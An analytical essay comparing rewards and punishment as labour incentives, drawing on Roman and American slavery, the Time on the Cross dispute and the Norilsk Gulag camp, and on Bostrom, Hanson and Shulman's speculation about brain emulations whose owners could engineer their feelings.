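The slave who faces the threat expects to end up at −9, so he would run away for almost any alternative, and a man alone in a port has plenty of chances. Sending a guard to stop him adds to the cost of using pain. The guard could also report how hard the slave tried, but an owner who can afford that has solved the information problem and no longer needs to judge by results.

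The example also shows why rewards can become very large. If trying raised the chance of a sale only from 0.25 to 0.3, the gap would have to be 2 / 0.05 = 40. No one would value better shoes that much. The largest reward a master can offer a slave is freedom, and in Dari-Mattiacci's theory, as the master's information gets worse, the reward increases until it reaches freedom.

But the information argument holds only if inflicting pain costs the owner something, for example through guards, injuries or runaways. If it costs nothing, a threat is cheaper than a reward on every task, however much the result depends on luck. Fenoaltea's argument doesn't depend on this cost, because in his theory fear spoils the work itself. The potter's owner preferred the bonus even though inflicting pain was free.

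### Whom masters freed

Dari-Mattiacci tested his theory by looking at manumission, the freeing of slaves, in Rome and the Atlantic world. If masters used freedom to reward work they couldn't observe, they should have freed managers, traders and craftsmen more often than field hands.

Rome seems to have freed many more slaves than the American South did, although the Roman figures are weak. Temin's figure comes from the historian Walter Scheidel, who assumed it for a demographic exercise. Another estimate, based on the yield of a Roman tax on manumission, is that about 16,000 slaves were freed each year out of three to four million. Fenoaltea reports that the historian P. A. Brunt dismissed such calculations as worthless.

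| Slaves | Share freed in five years | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Early Roman Empire | 10%, from age 25 | An assumption that Temin adopts |
| Late Roman Republic | 2% to 2.7% | The tax estimate in Fenoaltea |
| Louisiana, early nineteenth century | About 1% | A count of manumissions cited by Temin |
| United States, 1850 | About 0.2% | The census, cited by Temin |

Other evidence suggests that Roman slaves could expect to be free one day. Cicero mentioned six years as a normal term of captivity. In the surviving census returns from Roman Egypt, no male slave is older than 32, and Temin thinks it more likely that owners had freed the older men than that they had all died. Many former slaves recorded their status on their tombstones, apparently with pride.

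This comparison is a poor test of either theory, because the two societies differed in much more than the task. A freed Roman slave became a citizen, and his children bore little or no stigma. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1857 that freed black people could not be citizens. Freedom was still worth having in the United States, but it was worth less than in Rome. In Louisiana, an owner also had to go to court to grant it.

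The choice of incentive may also determine the task. American masters feared revolts led by educated slaves, and the law forbade teaching slaves to read. Masters could then use slaves mainly for simple work, which is the easiest to drive by force. Scheidel (2005) argued that the success of slavery depended on a society's values as well as on the type of work and the incentives.

Comparing occupations within one society avoids some of these problems. Fenoaltea cites the sociologist Orlando Patterson, who linked city living to high rates of manumission in places as different as Latin America, South Africa, Han China and the Islamic world. City slaves more often worked in crafts, trade and service. Temin thinks that skilled and educated slaves in Roman cities were motivated largely by hope, while unskilled slaves in the countryside may have lived much as American slaves did. In *Slavery and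 Technology in Pre-Industrial Contexts*, Rihll (2008) found that reward and persuasion were the main motivation for Greek and Roman slaves in skilled or careful work, and that the prospect of freedom gave them a reason to improve their methods.

Some skilled slaves were too useful to free. Roman law had no general way for a free man to act as another's agent, but whatever a slave acquired belonged to his master, so merchants used slaves to trade for them. Fenoaltea points out that these agents were more likely to remain slaves than other slaves managed by reward. An agent's work is among the hardest kinds of work to observe, so a count of manumissions leaves out some of the people to whom the information theory applies best.

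### Where the theories disagree

Crafts and management fit both theories, because most careful work is also hard to judge. To tell the theories apart, we need a job that requires care but is easy to check, or one that requires mostly effort but is hard to check. Copying a document requires care, but anyone who can read can compare the copy with the original. Fenoaltea would expect a threat to spoil the copying, while on the information theory a threat should work well. A messenger running alone through the hills needs mostly effort, which favours pain on Fenoaltea's view. But his master can't tell whether he dawdled or found the bridge down, which favours a reward on the information theory.

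Vineyards come close to the first case. Pruning needs care, but slaves working in a gang are easy to watch. *Men without hope* (2011) quotes the historian Keith Hopkins, who held that Roman writers on agriculture expected chained gangs to work their readers' land. Columella, the best Roman source on vines, wrote that chained slaves did most of the work in vineyards. This is awkward for Fenoaltea, since vines are his main example of a crop that can't stand rough treatment.

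He could reply that Columella disapproved of working land with chained gangs and wanted overseers who could manage men without cruelty. Columella even advised keeping slaves in the infirmary if they were only pretending to be ill. But his disapproval suggests that some owners did use chained gangs and cruel overseers. A better reply is that chains stop people from running away, so their use is little evidence of what makes people work. An owner can chain a man at night and still give him extra wine for good pruning.

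Household servants are a problem for the information theory because Roman masters often freed them, even though they worked where their masters could watch them. Fenoaltea can explain this by the care that domestic work needs. But masters also grew fond of people who lived in their houses, and watching a cook all day doesn't reveal whether he steals.

The most direct evidence that fear spoils careful work comes from free workers. Between 1908 and 1915, managers at the Watertown Arsenal in Massachusetts introduced new methods that included frequent punishment for mistakes. The machine-shop foreman complained that the men became "terror-stricken" and doubted whether they could read the drawings correctly, which made his job harder. The managers could see the mistakes well enough to punish them, so a lack of information can't explain why punishment failed. However, this is one foreman's complaint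 about a system he disliked, and figures for the spoiled parts would help.

On the whole, the evidence from slavery slightly favours the information theory. It explains why rewards could be as large as freedom, and it better accounts for the use of chained men in vineyards. Fenoaltea's theory better explains what happened at Watertown. Both theories could be true, and both imply that an owner should use the same incentive for a skilled potter.

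### Whether freedom was really a reward

Owners of skilled slaves also beat them, and the law allowed much worse. Temin accepts this, but argues that Roman society was cruel to almost everyone and that vivid stories of violence don't show what motivated most slaves from day to day. But when a threat works, the owner doesn't have to carry it out, so there is no violence to record. In Maryland and Virginia, owners sometimes disciplined slaves by renting them to mines. An ironworker who had heard about the mines had a reason to work well even if his own owner paid him bonuses and never punished him. So the history shows that owners needed more than threats to get skilled work, but it can't show that rewards alone would have been enough.

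Freedom is also an odd reward when the person granting it is the one withholding it. Like the prisoner's day off his sentence, it counts as a carrot by De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci's test, but it only gives back part of what the slave lost. Even the Romans didn't always treat slavery as the baseline. They sometimes punished a slave by forbidding his manumission for decades or for life, which makes sense only if he could otherwise have expected to be freed.

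The form of the incentive does carry over to free workers. Roman masters let a slave build up a *peculium*, a fund that he managed and could often use to buy his freedom. A free farm manager who gets a share of the profits on top of a decent salary has a similar reason to work hard when nobody is watching.

Many masters freed slaves for reasons unrelated to work. Some wanted loyal followers or a cash payment, and others freed people in their wills. In Louisiana, many of those freed were children under ten, and most of the adults were women, presumably the children's mothers. Children that young are unlikely to have earned freedom by skilled work. Columella freed women who had borne more than three children, which rewarded something any master could count.

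John McDonogh, the best-known American planter who let his slaves buy their freedom, ran a brickyard and a building firm with skilled mechanics. This fits both theories, but he also refused $5,000 for a man he was willing to free for $600, so Fenoaltea suspected that his motive was philanthropy.

Defenders of the incentive explanation can answer that these motives don't account for the size of some rewards. A master who wanted followers didn't need to let them leave with fortunes, yet some former Roman slaves became richer than senators. He also didn't need to sell a slave his freedom to take the slave's savings, which already belonged to the master by law. He let the slave keep them because a slave who expected to lose everything would have stopped earning. This is a good argument about the richest freedmen, but we can't infer from it how many ordinary manumissions were rewards for work.

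### From muscle to judgement

Machines now do much of the digging and hauling in rich countries. If the remaining work needs more care, or is harder to judge by its results, both theories imply that rewards should increasingly replace threats. Fenoaltea thought this helped to explain what he called the growing paternalism of his time.

But plenty of modern work doesn't fit this description. A warehouse packer's boxes are about as easy to count as filled crates. If the goods are cheap and the machine catches most mistakes, carelessness does little damage. Workers in such a job may use no more muscle than an accountant and still be easy to drive by threats.

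The theories also differ about the effects of better monitoring. On the information theory, software that records everything a skilled worker does should make threats more attractive, because the employer can now tell idleness from bad luck. Fenoaltea's theory implies that an anxious worker will still make mistakes, even when monitored this closely. Employers can also change the task to suit the incentive. If a firm splits a craft into twenty simple steps, each step needs less care and is easier to check, so threats that failed on the craftsman may work on the people who replace him.

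So the share of work that suits rewards depends partly on how employers choose to organise it. Neither theory identifies a kind of work that rewards cannot get done. Fenoaltea claims only that pain gets more effort than ordinary rewards do. An owner who stopped using pain would have to pay his diggers more or wait longer for the ditch.

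## The case that pleasant work could be the most productive

An orchard owner can pay a picker or beat him, but he can't change the picker's brain to make him enjoy picking apples, so employers have needed bonuses and whips. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discusses workers whose owners could make them enjoy their work by changing their minds directly.

### Bostrom's argument

The workers are emulations, hypothetical computer copies of human brains that think and work as the originals did. Bostrom imagines a future in which many investors own emulations, compete with one another and face no regulation.

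Bostrom starts from the premise that an owner could change an emulation's hedonic tone, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant its experience is, with the digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery. If so, we can infer little about how an emulation feels from its circumstances. Most people would hate to work constantly and never see their families again, but an emulation in that position might be delighted because its owner had set it to be. Bostrom also assumes that owners want the highest return on their investment, so they would make emulations happy or miserable depending on which got the most work done. The most productive feelings may vary from job to job.

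Suppose an emulated bookkeeper checks 100 accounts a day when she enjoys the work and 103 when she dreads making a mistake. An owner who cares only about output would choose dread for the extra 3%, however much worse it made her life. If she checked more accounts when she enjoyed the work, he would give her a happy life for the same reason.

A reward has to depend on the work, so a pleasant mood alone doesn't count as one. If a bookkeeper felt wonderful all day whatever she did, the feeling would give her no reason to open the accounts. But if she enjoyed the bookkeeping itself, the enjoyment would start when she worked and end when she stopped. An owner who could make her enjoy the task would therefore give her both a pleasant mood and a reason to work.

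### Joyful eagerness or anxious care

In Bostrom's hopeful case, the best state of mind for most jobs is "joyful eagerness", and the emulations live in something like paradise. They don't have to suffer injury or sickness. Virtual scenery takes few resources to produce, so they could work in mountaintop palaces or on beaches, without noise, fumes or insects.

In his dark case, joyful workers are too prone to creative leaps that most employers don't want, and the most productive attitude is a sullen or anxious fixation on getting the job done without mistakes. He compares working at full effort to running on a steep treadmill with aching muscles and more than 49 years until the next break, which will also be the runner's death. He says only that we can't rule this out.

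People's reported happiness might seem to support the view that pleasant work could be the most productive. Bostrom cites the World Values Survey, in which most people call themselves quite happy or very happy, with an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. Studies of how often people feel good and bad moods give a net score of about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. If people in most times, places and jobs have been at least moderately happy, then moderate happiness may be useful, and owners of sentient workers would have a reason to preserve it.

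Bostrom thinks this is weak evidence, because a mood that helped hunter-gatherers on the savanna may not help a modified emulation do accounting. He also suggests that people may be cheerful partly because it makes a good impression. Someone who seems healthy, well liked and confident about the future is more popular, so evolution may have made humans more cheerful than they need to be to get things done. The extra cheer would be useless to an owner unless the job involved making a good impression, as a receptionist's might. This is a conjecture, but it weakens the inference from human happiness as long as it is plausible.

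The anxious bookkeeper also conflicts with Fenoaltea's theory, in which fear spoils careful work. The two ideas may apply to different amounts of fear, since a little worry might help a bookkeeper whom terror would ruin. An overseer with a whip can't control the amount very well, but an owner of emulations who could set it exactly would choose the most productive level, which might still be unpleasant. Evidence about mood and output in human workers can settle only part of this, since an owner could give emulations moods that no human has had.

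Bostrom adds that pleasure and pain may eventually disappear from work. Emulations would have them because animal brains do. The designers of an advanced artificial agent might find it more effective to give it an explicit utility function, a rule for scoring outcomes, instead of anything that works like pleasure or pain. Competition might also replace emulations with machines that aren't conscious, which Bostrom thinks could remove almost all value from the future. The question of how to motivate sentient minds doesn't apply to unconscious workers. If well-being depends only on how one feels, it doesn't apply to conscious workers without pleasure or pain either.

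### Motivation without pain

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) reports the philosopher David Pearce's 1995 argument that biological minds could run on "gradients of bliss" instead of the full range from pain to pleasure. On this view, a worker needs some outcomes to feel better than others, but all of them can be pleasant.

In the earlier example, success had to leave the picker 5 better off than failure before he would try. An ordinary picker might feel 2 when he succeeds and −3 when he fails, while a redesigned picker could feel 20 and 15. The gap is 5 in both cases, so by the same arithmetic the redesigned picker would try just as hard, and he would feel better when he failed than the ordinary picker does when he succeeds. Whether a mind could function like this is a separate and harder question.

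The fall from 20 to 15 is a punishment if the baseline is 20. But the picker is well off even when he fails, if we measure from the hedonic zero, the neutral point that an owner can't move.

Shulman and Bostrom explain that humans evolved to feel pleasure sparingly, as motivation for behaviour that led to surviving offspring. Hunger limits the pleasure of eating, only a few people can enjoy high status, and boredom dulls most other pleasures. Bonuses at work also become less exciting with repetition. Shulman and Bostrom think designers could loosen these limits in digital minds. Doing the same for humans might require surgery or complicated drugs, and a drastic change could destroy parts of human nature that people value.

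They also point out that a digital mind could have desires that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish for somebody to press a red button. They are interested in welfare, but an employer could use the same idea to motivate a worker at almost no cost, by pressing the button each time the worker finished a file. Some philosophers would deny that this benefits the worker, because they don't count satisfying unreasonable desires, such as an obsession with counting blades of grass, as a benefit. On their view, the button would motivate the worker without rewarding it.

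Pearce's proposal would make pain unnecessary. In *The Logic of Pain and the Poverty of Punishment*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel gives a reason to think pain is also a poor way to train complex minds. His understanding of the insect research is that cockroaches and wasps learn about as well from punishment as from reward. But dogs and humans learn erratically from punishment, and it can leave them depressed or vengeful. He suggests that insects work directly towards the raw signal, while dogs and people treat it as one input to goals they have formed themselves.

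Goertzel distinguishes this raw signal, which he calls "proto-pain", from full pain. He thinks full pain occurs when something interrupts a self-modelling process in the mind before it can model the change. An animal that tastes a poisonous berry has to spit it out at once, however uncomfortable the interruption. He concludes that a mind could avoid nearly all full pain if it had enough resources to track its own changes and lived away from severe dangers and overwhelming temptations. He mentions pain asymbolia, a condition in which people notice pain without minding it, as partial support.

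This is only a sketch, and it doesn't show that rewards are better than punishments. If complex minds interpret punishments in light of their own goals, they do the same with rewards. A picker who is offered ten dollars to work faster may conclude that the foreman thinks he is lazy. So Goertzel's explanation implies that crude incentives of both kinds will misfire, and we need other evidence that punishments misfire more. His method of avoiding pain also takes computing power, which an owner facing competition would cut if it didn't pay for itself.

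### Willing workers in *The Age of Em*

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes an emulation economy. He assumes that brains remain poorly understood, so people can copy emulations and make a limited set of small changes but can't redesign them. Willing workers would therefore have to come mainly from selection.

In Hanson's scenario, competition directs most wages to copies of the thousand most productive humans, who tend to be conscientious, agreeable and not neurotic. They are workaholics who may work twelve hours of each day as they experience it. Because anyone can add more copies, almost all wages fall to within about a factor of four of what it costs to run an emulation. Hanson says these poor workers still need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain or sickness, and that they spend their leisure in very comfortable virtual worlds. He thinks most would find it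 good to be an emulation.

Hanson, however, thinks stronger competition would lead owners to use more punishment at work. He allows that this could include direct pain, in a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted in a critical review for Econlib (2016). But he takes the extreme rarity of pain in today's workplaces as a sign that it is seldom useful in advanced industrial jobs.

Caplan replied that pain is rare today because free workers would quit. Where workers couldn't quit, as under Stalin and Hitler, their masters used pain freely. He says fear of execution strongly motivated even Stalin's nuclear scientists. This is a good objection to Hanson's inference, since pain also disappears in Chwe's model once workers have good alternatives, however well it motivates them.

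In a later post, Caplan (2016) also argued that an owner could find out what an emulation can do by making a few dozen copies, giving them life-or-death reasons to excel, and seeing what they achieve. The owner could then threaten every other copy with horrible pain unless it did as well. If masters rewarded skilled slaves because they couldn't tell idleness from inability, copying would remove much of the reason to reward emulations.

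Hanson replied in *Oarsman Pay Parable*, on Overcoming Bias, agreeing that owners would know an emulation's general abilities but saying that in a complex job, most of what a boss can't see is the situation at the time. Suppose an emulated ship's captain waits in port for more cargo and loses a week. The owner may know exactly how able she is and still not know whether waiting was sensible. Hanson also shared Fenoaltea's worries about sabotage and about fear impairing thought.

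Peter McCluskey raised a further difficulty in a comment on Caplan's post. Emulations may run so much faster than humans that three or four years would pass for them between a human owner's daily checks. The owner could use fast emulations as overseers, but would then have to motivate the overseers.

Caplan's position also contains a tension. He expects owners to copy humble workaholics who are content to serve, but the more content these workers are, the less an owner gains by threatening them. Hanson doubts that docile people would be the best workers, since docility goes with neuroticism and neurotic people are less productive. Caplan doesn't believe that emulations would be conscious, so he thinks their slavery would be a fine outcome for humans.

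Hanson argues separately that slavery would seldom be profitable. If an emulation costs $10 a year to run and a free one earns $11, an owner gains at most $1 a year by enslaving it, and guards could easily cost more than that. In *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, he accepts that complete control might be efficient for some jobs but thinks most would be too complex for it.

However, the free emulation does not work for rewards alone, because if it stops earning, it soon can't afford the computer it runs on. Hanson says it could avoid deletion by running more slowly, which costs less. Even so, it resembles a hungry man working for a wage, and how free it is depends partly on how bearable life at the slower speed is.

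One of the stranger possibilities in the book would make rewards much cheaper. *Book Review* (Alexander, 2016) describes an emulation that spends every day on holiday. Each morning its employer makes a thousand copies, which remember a life of constant holidays and work cheerfully for 24 hours before the employer deletes them. One holiday thus supports a thousand days of work. If the holidaymaker costs as much to run as a worker, the holiday adds only 0.1% to the cost of the work.

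The copies get the memory of the holiday before they have done anything, so by De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci's test it is not a reward for working. The memory puts them in a good mood, and the arrangement relies on their willingness to work. It also depends on how they feel about deletion. Hanson expects emulations to regard the end of a short-lived copy as something they choose not to remember, rather than as a death. An emulation that disagreed might be much less happy during its last afternoon.

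### What a unit of pleasure costs

If an owner can produce feelings directly, whether pleasure takes more resources than pain becomes partly an engineering question. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), a post on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium, Carl Shulman imagined one computer that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy and another that does the same for pain. By default, he expected the two to produce equal amounts. Pain and pleasure both need connections to memory, decision-making and conscious reflection, and he saw no reason why these should take more energy for one than for the other.

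The worst human pains appear stronger than the best pleasures, which seems to count against pleasant work being the most productive. Shulman thought that evolution explains this difference. A deadly injury prevents an animal from having any more offspring, while a single mating adds very little to its reproductive success, so natural selection favoured extreme pain more than extreme pleasure. An engineer designing a mind could ignore these reproductive stakes.

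The commenter Gwern objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so if pain goes with disorder and pleasure with order, pleasure will always be harder to create and maintain. Shulman replied that evolution had reason to attach pain to damage, but designers of artificial minds need not do the same.

Knutsson (2017) thought the claim was too unclear to assess. He asked whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, which nobody can answer without knowing what counts as one unit of each. He considered defining a unit as the smallest noticeable difference. But a machine could produce huge numbers of barely noticeable differences without seeming to feel anything strongly, so this definition may miss what matters. He also noted that Shulman left out the cost of developing the machines. Even if pleasure and pain machines ran equally efficiently, a pain machine might be cheaper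 or easier to build.

Another reply, described in Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection*, is that people mainly seek to satisfy bothersome needs, so there may be no pleasure beyond perfect contentment. If this is right, Pearce's gradients of bliss are impossible, and every reward is a relief from something. People who have enjoyed an unexpected piece of music will probably doubt this view, though its defenders could answer that the listeners were slightly restless before the music began.

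Knutsson's demand for a definition is fair, and Shulman's symmetry is best treated as a guess. Even if it is correct, and a unit of pleasure takes the same resources to produce as a unit of pain, threatening the picker would take a quarter of the resources of rewarding him, because it produces 1 expected unit of pain rather than 4 of pleasure. Shulman's machines also do no work, so the comparison doesn't show how a feeling affects output.

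A stronger point in favour of reward is that both feelings might be very cheap to produce. If a unit of either costs a tenth of a cent, the bonus costs 0.4 cents and the threat 0.1 cents. The owner saves 0.3 cents by using pain, but would lose more than that if a frightened worker spoiled a single apple. At such prices, the owner should care much more about how each feeling affects the work than about what it costs.

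### A mind made to love its work

If the hopeful case is right and owners fill the world with emulations that love bookkeeping, many people would still feel that someone had wronged them. Bostrom accepts in a footnote that the outcome could be deeply objectionable even if every worker were always pleased, although moral theories disagree about why.

One explanation is that an owner who designs a worker's desires also designs its consent. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that an AI capable of informed consent should not be used for work without it. But they don't think consent is always enough, particularly when someone has engineered it. They add that an unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. This could happen even if nobody redesigned the worker's desires. A reader of Caplan's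 post suggested copying people who already enjoy serving others. The first of them might consent freely, but a billion copies might still greatly weaken their own bargaining position and everyone else's.

The worker's outside option can't serve as a baseline here either, because a mind that the employer created would not otherwise have existed, so the employer could describe its whole life as a gift.

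Defenders can reply that nobody chooses their first desires. A woman who loves carpentry because she grew up in her father's workshop isn't a victim, even if he hoped she would take over the business. Bostrom and Shulman agree that giving an AI specific motivations is not generally wrong, though particular ways of doing it may be. They say designers should create minds that are likely to approve of having been created. They add that designers should avoid creating a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve, because the approval could be built in too.

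I think this reply succeeds against the claim that designing a willing worker always wrongs it. It is weaker when the design also removes the worker's ability to want anything else. The carpenter can become a nurse at forty and her father can't stop her, but a bookkeeper whose owner has made her unable to tire of accounts has no such protection, however much she enjoys them.

### Feelings that nobody would choose

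The other objection is that owners may find misery more profitable. Bostrom's argument doesn't rule this out, and the emulated bookkeeper lost a happy life for three extra accounts a day. Bostrom thinks it would be valuable to ensure that someone could intervene if things went badly. He also suggests letting minds choose oblivion if life became permanently worse than death.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that digital minds should spend the overwhelming portion of their subjective time above the zero point, and no time far below it. They also suggest that society should regulate the creation of minds by firms and states that seek a profit, so that nobody creates a mind that won't have an adequately good life. Under these rules, an owner could still punish a contented worker by docking its pay or briefly making it slightly uncomfortable, but could not rely on dread to keep it working.

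A rule of this kind reduces output by at most the amount the forbidden feeling would have added. If dread raises the bookkeeper's output from 100 accounts to 103, banning it loses three accounts. A firm that gave up dread alone might lose its customers to firms that didn't, but a rule for all firms would let them compete on equal terms. Bostrom and Shulman likewise prefer coordinated action to burdens that only the most conscientious developers take on.

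Enforcement would be difficult. Inspectors would need a zero point they could check, and Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that it is hard to identify. Owners could also mistreat minds unseen inside private computers. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital inspector could examine everything on a machine, report any crime, and then discard its own memories to protect the owner's privacy.

Hanson warns in *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, on Overcoming Bias, that generous rules can make cheating more profitable. If an emulation costs $10 a year to run and the law keeps wages at $100, anyone who secretly copies one and tortures it into working can keep the $90 difference. He would rather let wages fall until cheating gains little. But a rule that workers must be content need not raise wages much. If contented bookkeepers are only 3% less productive than frightened ones, an owner gains about 3% by breaking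 the rule, and a modest chance of a large fine could be enough to deter him.

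## What slavery and labour camps show

Planters in the American South and commanders of Soviet labour camps could punish their workers almost as they liked, but their records show that they also used rewards. Historians disagree about how much. People with this much power should have had little use for rewards if punishment were always the cheaper way to get work done.

### The dispute over *Time on the Cross*

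Fogel and Engerman argued in *Time on the Cross* that planters relied on rewards much more than historians had thought. They described planters as businessmen who used both force and rewards to get the largest product at the lowest cost. In an essay on the book for the Economic History Association, Weiss writes that their most controversial claim was that slaves worked hard because planters rewarded them, not because anyone drove them.

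Critics replied that the book contained little evidence of rewards. Fogel and Engerman had mostly inferred them from plantations' output, slaves' living standards, the better jobs that some slaves held, and how seldom owners seemed to use the whip. Most of this is weak evidence. High output doesn't show how an owner got it, and an owner who feeds all his slaves equally well gives none of them a reason to work harder. Fogel and Engerman's argument therefore depended heavily on their evidence that whipping was rare.

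The evidence about whipping came from the diary of Bennet Barrow, a Louisiana planter. He recorded 160 whippings in 1840 and 1841, which Fogel and Engerman converted into 0.7 whippings per field hand per year. In *Slavery and the Numbers Game*, first published in 1975, the labour historian Gutman (2003) attacked both the figure and how they used it. According to a summary from San José State University, Fogel and Engerman took the number of slaves from an inventory of Barrow's estate made when he died in 1854. The 1840 census gives a much lower number.

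| | Using the 1854 inventory | Using the 1840 census |
|---|---|---|
| Slaves on the plantation | 200 | 129 |
| Field hands, at the same proportion | About 120 | About 77 |
| Whippings per hand per year | 0.7 | 1.03 |
| Slaves whom nobody whipped in the two years | 90 | Fewer than 20 |

Gutman thought the more relevant figure was how often anyone on Barrow's plantation used the whip, which was once every 4.56 days. A field hand who was whipped once a year could have seen or heard about eighty whippings in that time, and each may have changed how he behaved. Barrow knew that punishing one slave in public could influence the others. When an overseer caught a slave named Dennis just before Christmas in 1839, Barrow planned to exhibit him, wearing a red flannel cap, on a scaffold in the middle of the slave quarters over the holiday.

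Barrow was also only one planter, and Gutman doubted that he was typical.

### Why a count of whippings can't measure fear

The number of whippings depends on how often workers do something the owner punishes and how readily he has them whipped for it. Suppose that on one plantation the overseer whips workers every time they pick too little, and they are so frightened that each falls short only once a year. On another, the owner pays a bonus for good picking. Each worker there falls short five times a year, and the overseer whips them for one shortfall in five. Both plantations average one whipping per worker a year, but fear motivates most of the work on the first and much less of it on the second.

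The economist Eric Hilt, writing for The Economic Historian, thinks economic historians are very unlikely to again judge the effects of fear by counting whippings, because they now have better tools for analysing threats, including Chwe's model.

A count of whippings also leaves out the other ways an owner could hurt a slave. Sutch (2018), in *The Economics of African American Slavery*, estimates that a Maryland teenager in 1850 had a 12% to 16% chance of being sold to a trader within ten years. Owners probably made most of these sales for money, but a slave who had seen his neighbours' children sold had good reason not to annoy his owner, even if his owner never hit anyone.

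The same problem limits Gutman's argument. He held that slaves worked because of the constant threat of violence, but frequent whipping doesn't rule out that some also worked for rewards. He therefore used what Barrow wrote about Christmas to argue separately that Barrow had no system of rewards. Barrow gave his slaves more than $500 in 1838 and $700 in 1840, or about $5 each. In 1842 he wrote that times were too hard to give them anything beyond food and drink. A gift that depends on the owner's finances gives a slave little reason to pick faster.

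However, Barrow kept two men in chains over Christmas in 1836, one of them for bad conduct during the cotton picking. A slave could therefore lose the holiday, so it worked partly as a threat.

Better evidence comes from the cotton-picking records that Sutch describes. Overseers weighed what each person picked, and used the weights both to reward the best pickers and to punish slow ones, often with a whip. Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode collected 704,800 of these daily records from 142 plantations. Between 1811 and 1860, the amount a slave picked in a day tripled in the western cotton states and doubled on the Atlantic coast. Olmstead and Rhode found that much of this increase came from new varieties of cotton rather than from harsher driving or better rewards. The new plants were taller and carried more cotton, so slaves could pick more with the same effort.

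The dispute has since narrowed. Weiss says there is little question that rewards partly motivated slaves. Sutch, one of the book's leading critics, reports that Fogel later acknowledged that high output required long hours of intense work under the constant threat of physical punishment. Planters therefore used both rewards and punishment, but nobody has been able to measure how much of the work each motivated.

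### Gang labour

Fogel and Engerman claimed that large plantations owed their productivity to gang labour. As they described it, one gang chopped out weeds with hoes while another followed with ploughs, so that each put pressure on the other, as on an assembly line. They calculated that slave farms were 28% more efficient than free farms in the South. They also thought free people refused to work in gangs. If so, force could get some productive work done that wages could not.

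Whether people refuse a job depends on the pay. Suppose a man grows $100 worth of cotton a year on his own farm and would produce $128 worth in a gang. A planter could offer him up to $28 extra to join. If he wouldn't join for less than $50 extra, the planter would lose money by hiring him, and only force will get him into the gang. The hardship to the man, which he values at $50 or more, is then greater than the $28 he adds to the harvest. Like the work in the orchard, this is work an owner would demand only if he could inflict pain for free.

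Later research has cast doubt on whether gangs mattered this much. Sutch says that Fogel and Engerman gave no evidence that such gangs were widespread in the last decades of slavery. They quoted the traveller Frederick Law Olmsted on the hard work of a hoe gang, but left out his remark that the whip was evidently in constant use. The economic historian Gavin Wright argues that planters were giving up the gang system by 1840. Olmstead and Rhode found almost no planters of the time who praised the system's productivity.

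The 28% figure is also doubtful. It measures revenue, and Fogel and Engerman took their data from 1859, an extraordinarily good year for cotton. Wright compared farms that grew the same mix of crops and found no advantage for those with slaves. Economists have since tried several other statistical methods and got widely different results. The idea that slave farming was efficient still has many supporters. In a 1995 survey of economic historians that Weiss reports, only 28% of those in economics and 35% of those in history rejected it.

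Hilt describes a rival explanation, in which slavery's main advantage was that owners could put workers where they wanted them. A planter could buy labour and move it to new land where there was nobody to hire. At harvest he could send everyone into the fields, including people who normally did other jobs. On this view, force was useful mainly for moving people, and less for making them work faster. Free people might have moved for enough money, but the American evidence doesn't show how much. The Soviet government had the same difficulty getting workers to the Arctic, and its officials left more detailed records.

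### Punishment that bought no work

Some of the violence on plantations may have had little to do with output. In *Power Corrupts, Slavery Edition* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson discusses a book of advice on managing slaves, written mostly by Southern owners in the mid-nineteenth century. He had thought that owners used pain mainly to make people work harder at simple jobs, but the book changed his mind. Slaves worked long hours, but so did most poor Europeans, and owners tended to expect about the same effort from everyone of similar age, sex and health, even when some could have done more.

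Owners wrote at length about slaves' conduct. They made rules about when slaves should sleep and wash, what they should wear, whom they could marry, who could cook, and which church they could attend. Some owners enforced these rules with scoldings, fines or lost privileges, but most used beatings. Owners often argued against letting slaves visit other plantations because they might find the rules there more lenient.

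Hanson also blames badly supervised overseers. Few had a share in the profits, because owners feared that a man who changed jobs often would work the slaves too hard for a quick gain. But owners could see a good harvest more easily than the harm done to the slaves, so overseers were still tempted to overwork them. Some owners insisted on approving every punishment. Others left punishment to the overseer and refused to hear complaints, which left the worst overseers free to beat and rape.

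If Hanson is right, owners could have given up much of their violence without losing any cotton. This would also fit Smith's suspicion that slavery survived partly because people enjoy dominating others. But owners who advised other owners had an interest in seeming orderly and restrained. Some of the rules also helped keep the work going, since a slave who couldn't leave the plantation was less likely to escape, and one who went to bed early could start picking at dawn. And even if an owner demanded the same hours from everybody, he still needed some way to stop people from leaving early.

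### Food and pay at Norilsk

Borodkin and Ertz's *Coercion versus Motivation* examines Norilsk, an Arctic mining and metalworking camp in the Gulag, the labour camp system run by the Soviet interior ministry. Norilsk held about 92,000 prisoners at its peak in 1951. Under instructions issued in 1939, officials could punish bad workers by isolating them for twenty days, stopping their letters for six months or cutting their rations. They could also prosecute anyone who persistently refused to work.

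Food was among the most important incentives. Each prisoner had a norm, the amount of work officials expected from him. The norms at Norilsk were the same as in civilian industry, despite the Arctic climate. Prisoners who missed their norm usually got less food, and those who exceeded it got more. The best workers could also earn boots or coats, better housing, access to a separate dining room, and good seats in the camp theatre.

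Cutting a prisoner's food when he misses his work norm is a poor way to make him work, because hunger weakens him and he then misses the next norm too. In *Compensation Versus Coercion in the Soviet GULAG*, Borodkin and Ertz report that dysentery and tuberculosis often followed such cuts. They describe rations tied to output as a mixture of reward and coercion, since prisoners were already close to subsistence.

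In 1937 managers at Norilsk presented a punishment as a reward. To spend less on cash bonuses, they cut 400 grams of bread from the basic ration and offered it as "bonus bread". Prisoners who earned the bonus were getting bread they would previously have received anyway, and the others got 400 grams less than before.

Cash mattered less until about 1950. Bonuses averaged around two roubles a day, and managers often spent less on them than planned, because this made their costs look lower. In 1942 an engineer named Gayevsky proposed an improvement that saved 185,100 roubles. He received 100 roubles and permission to eat the engineers' meals, and the meals seem to have mattered more to him.

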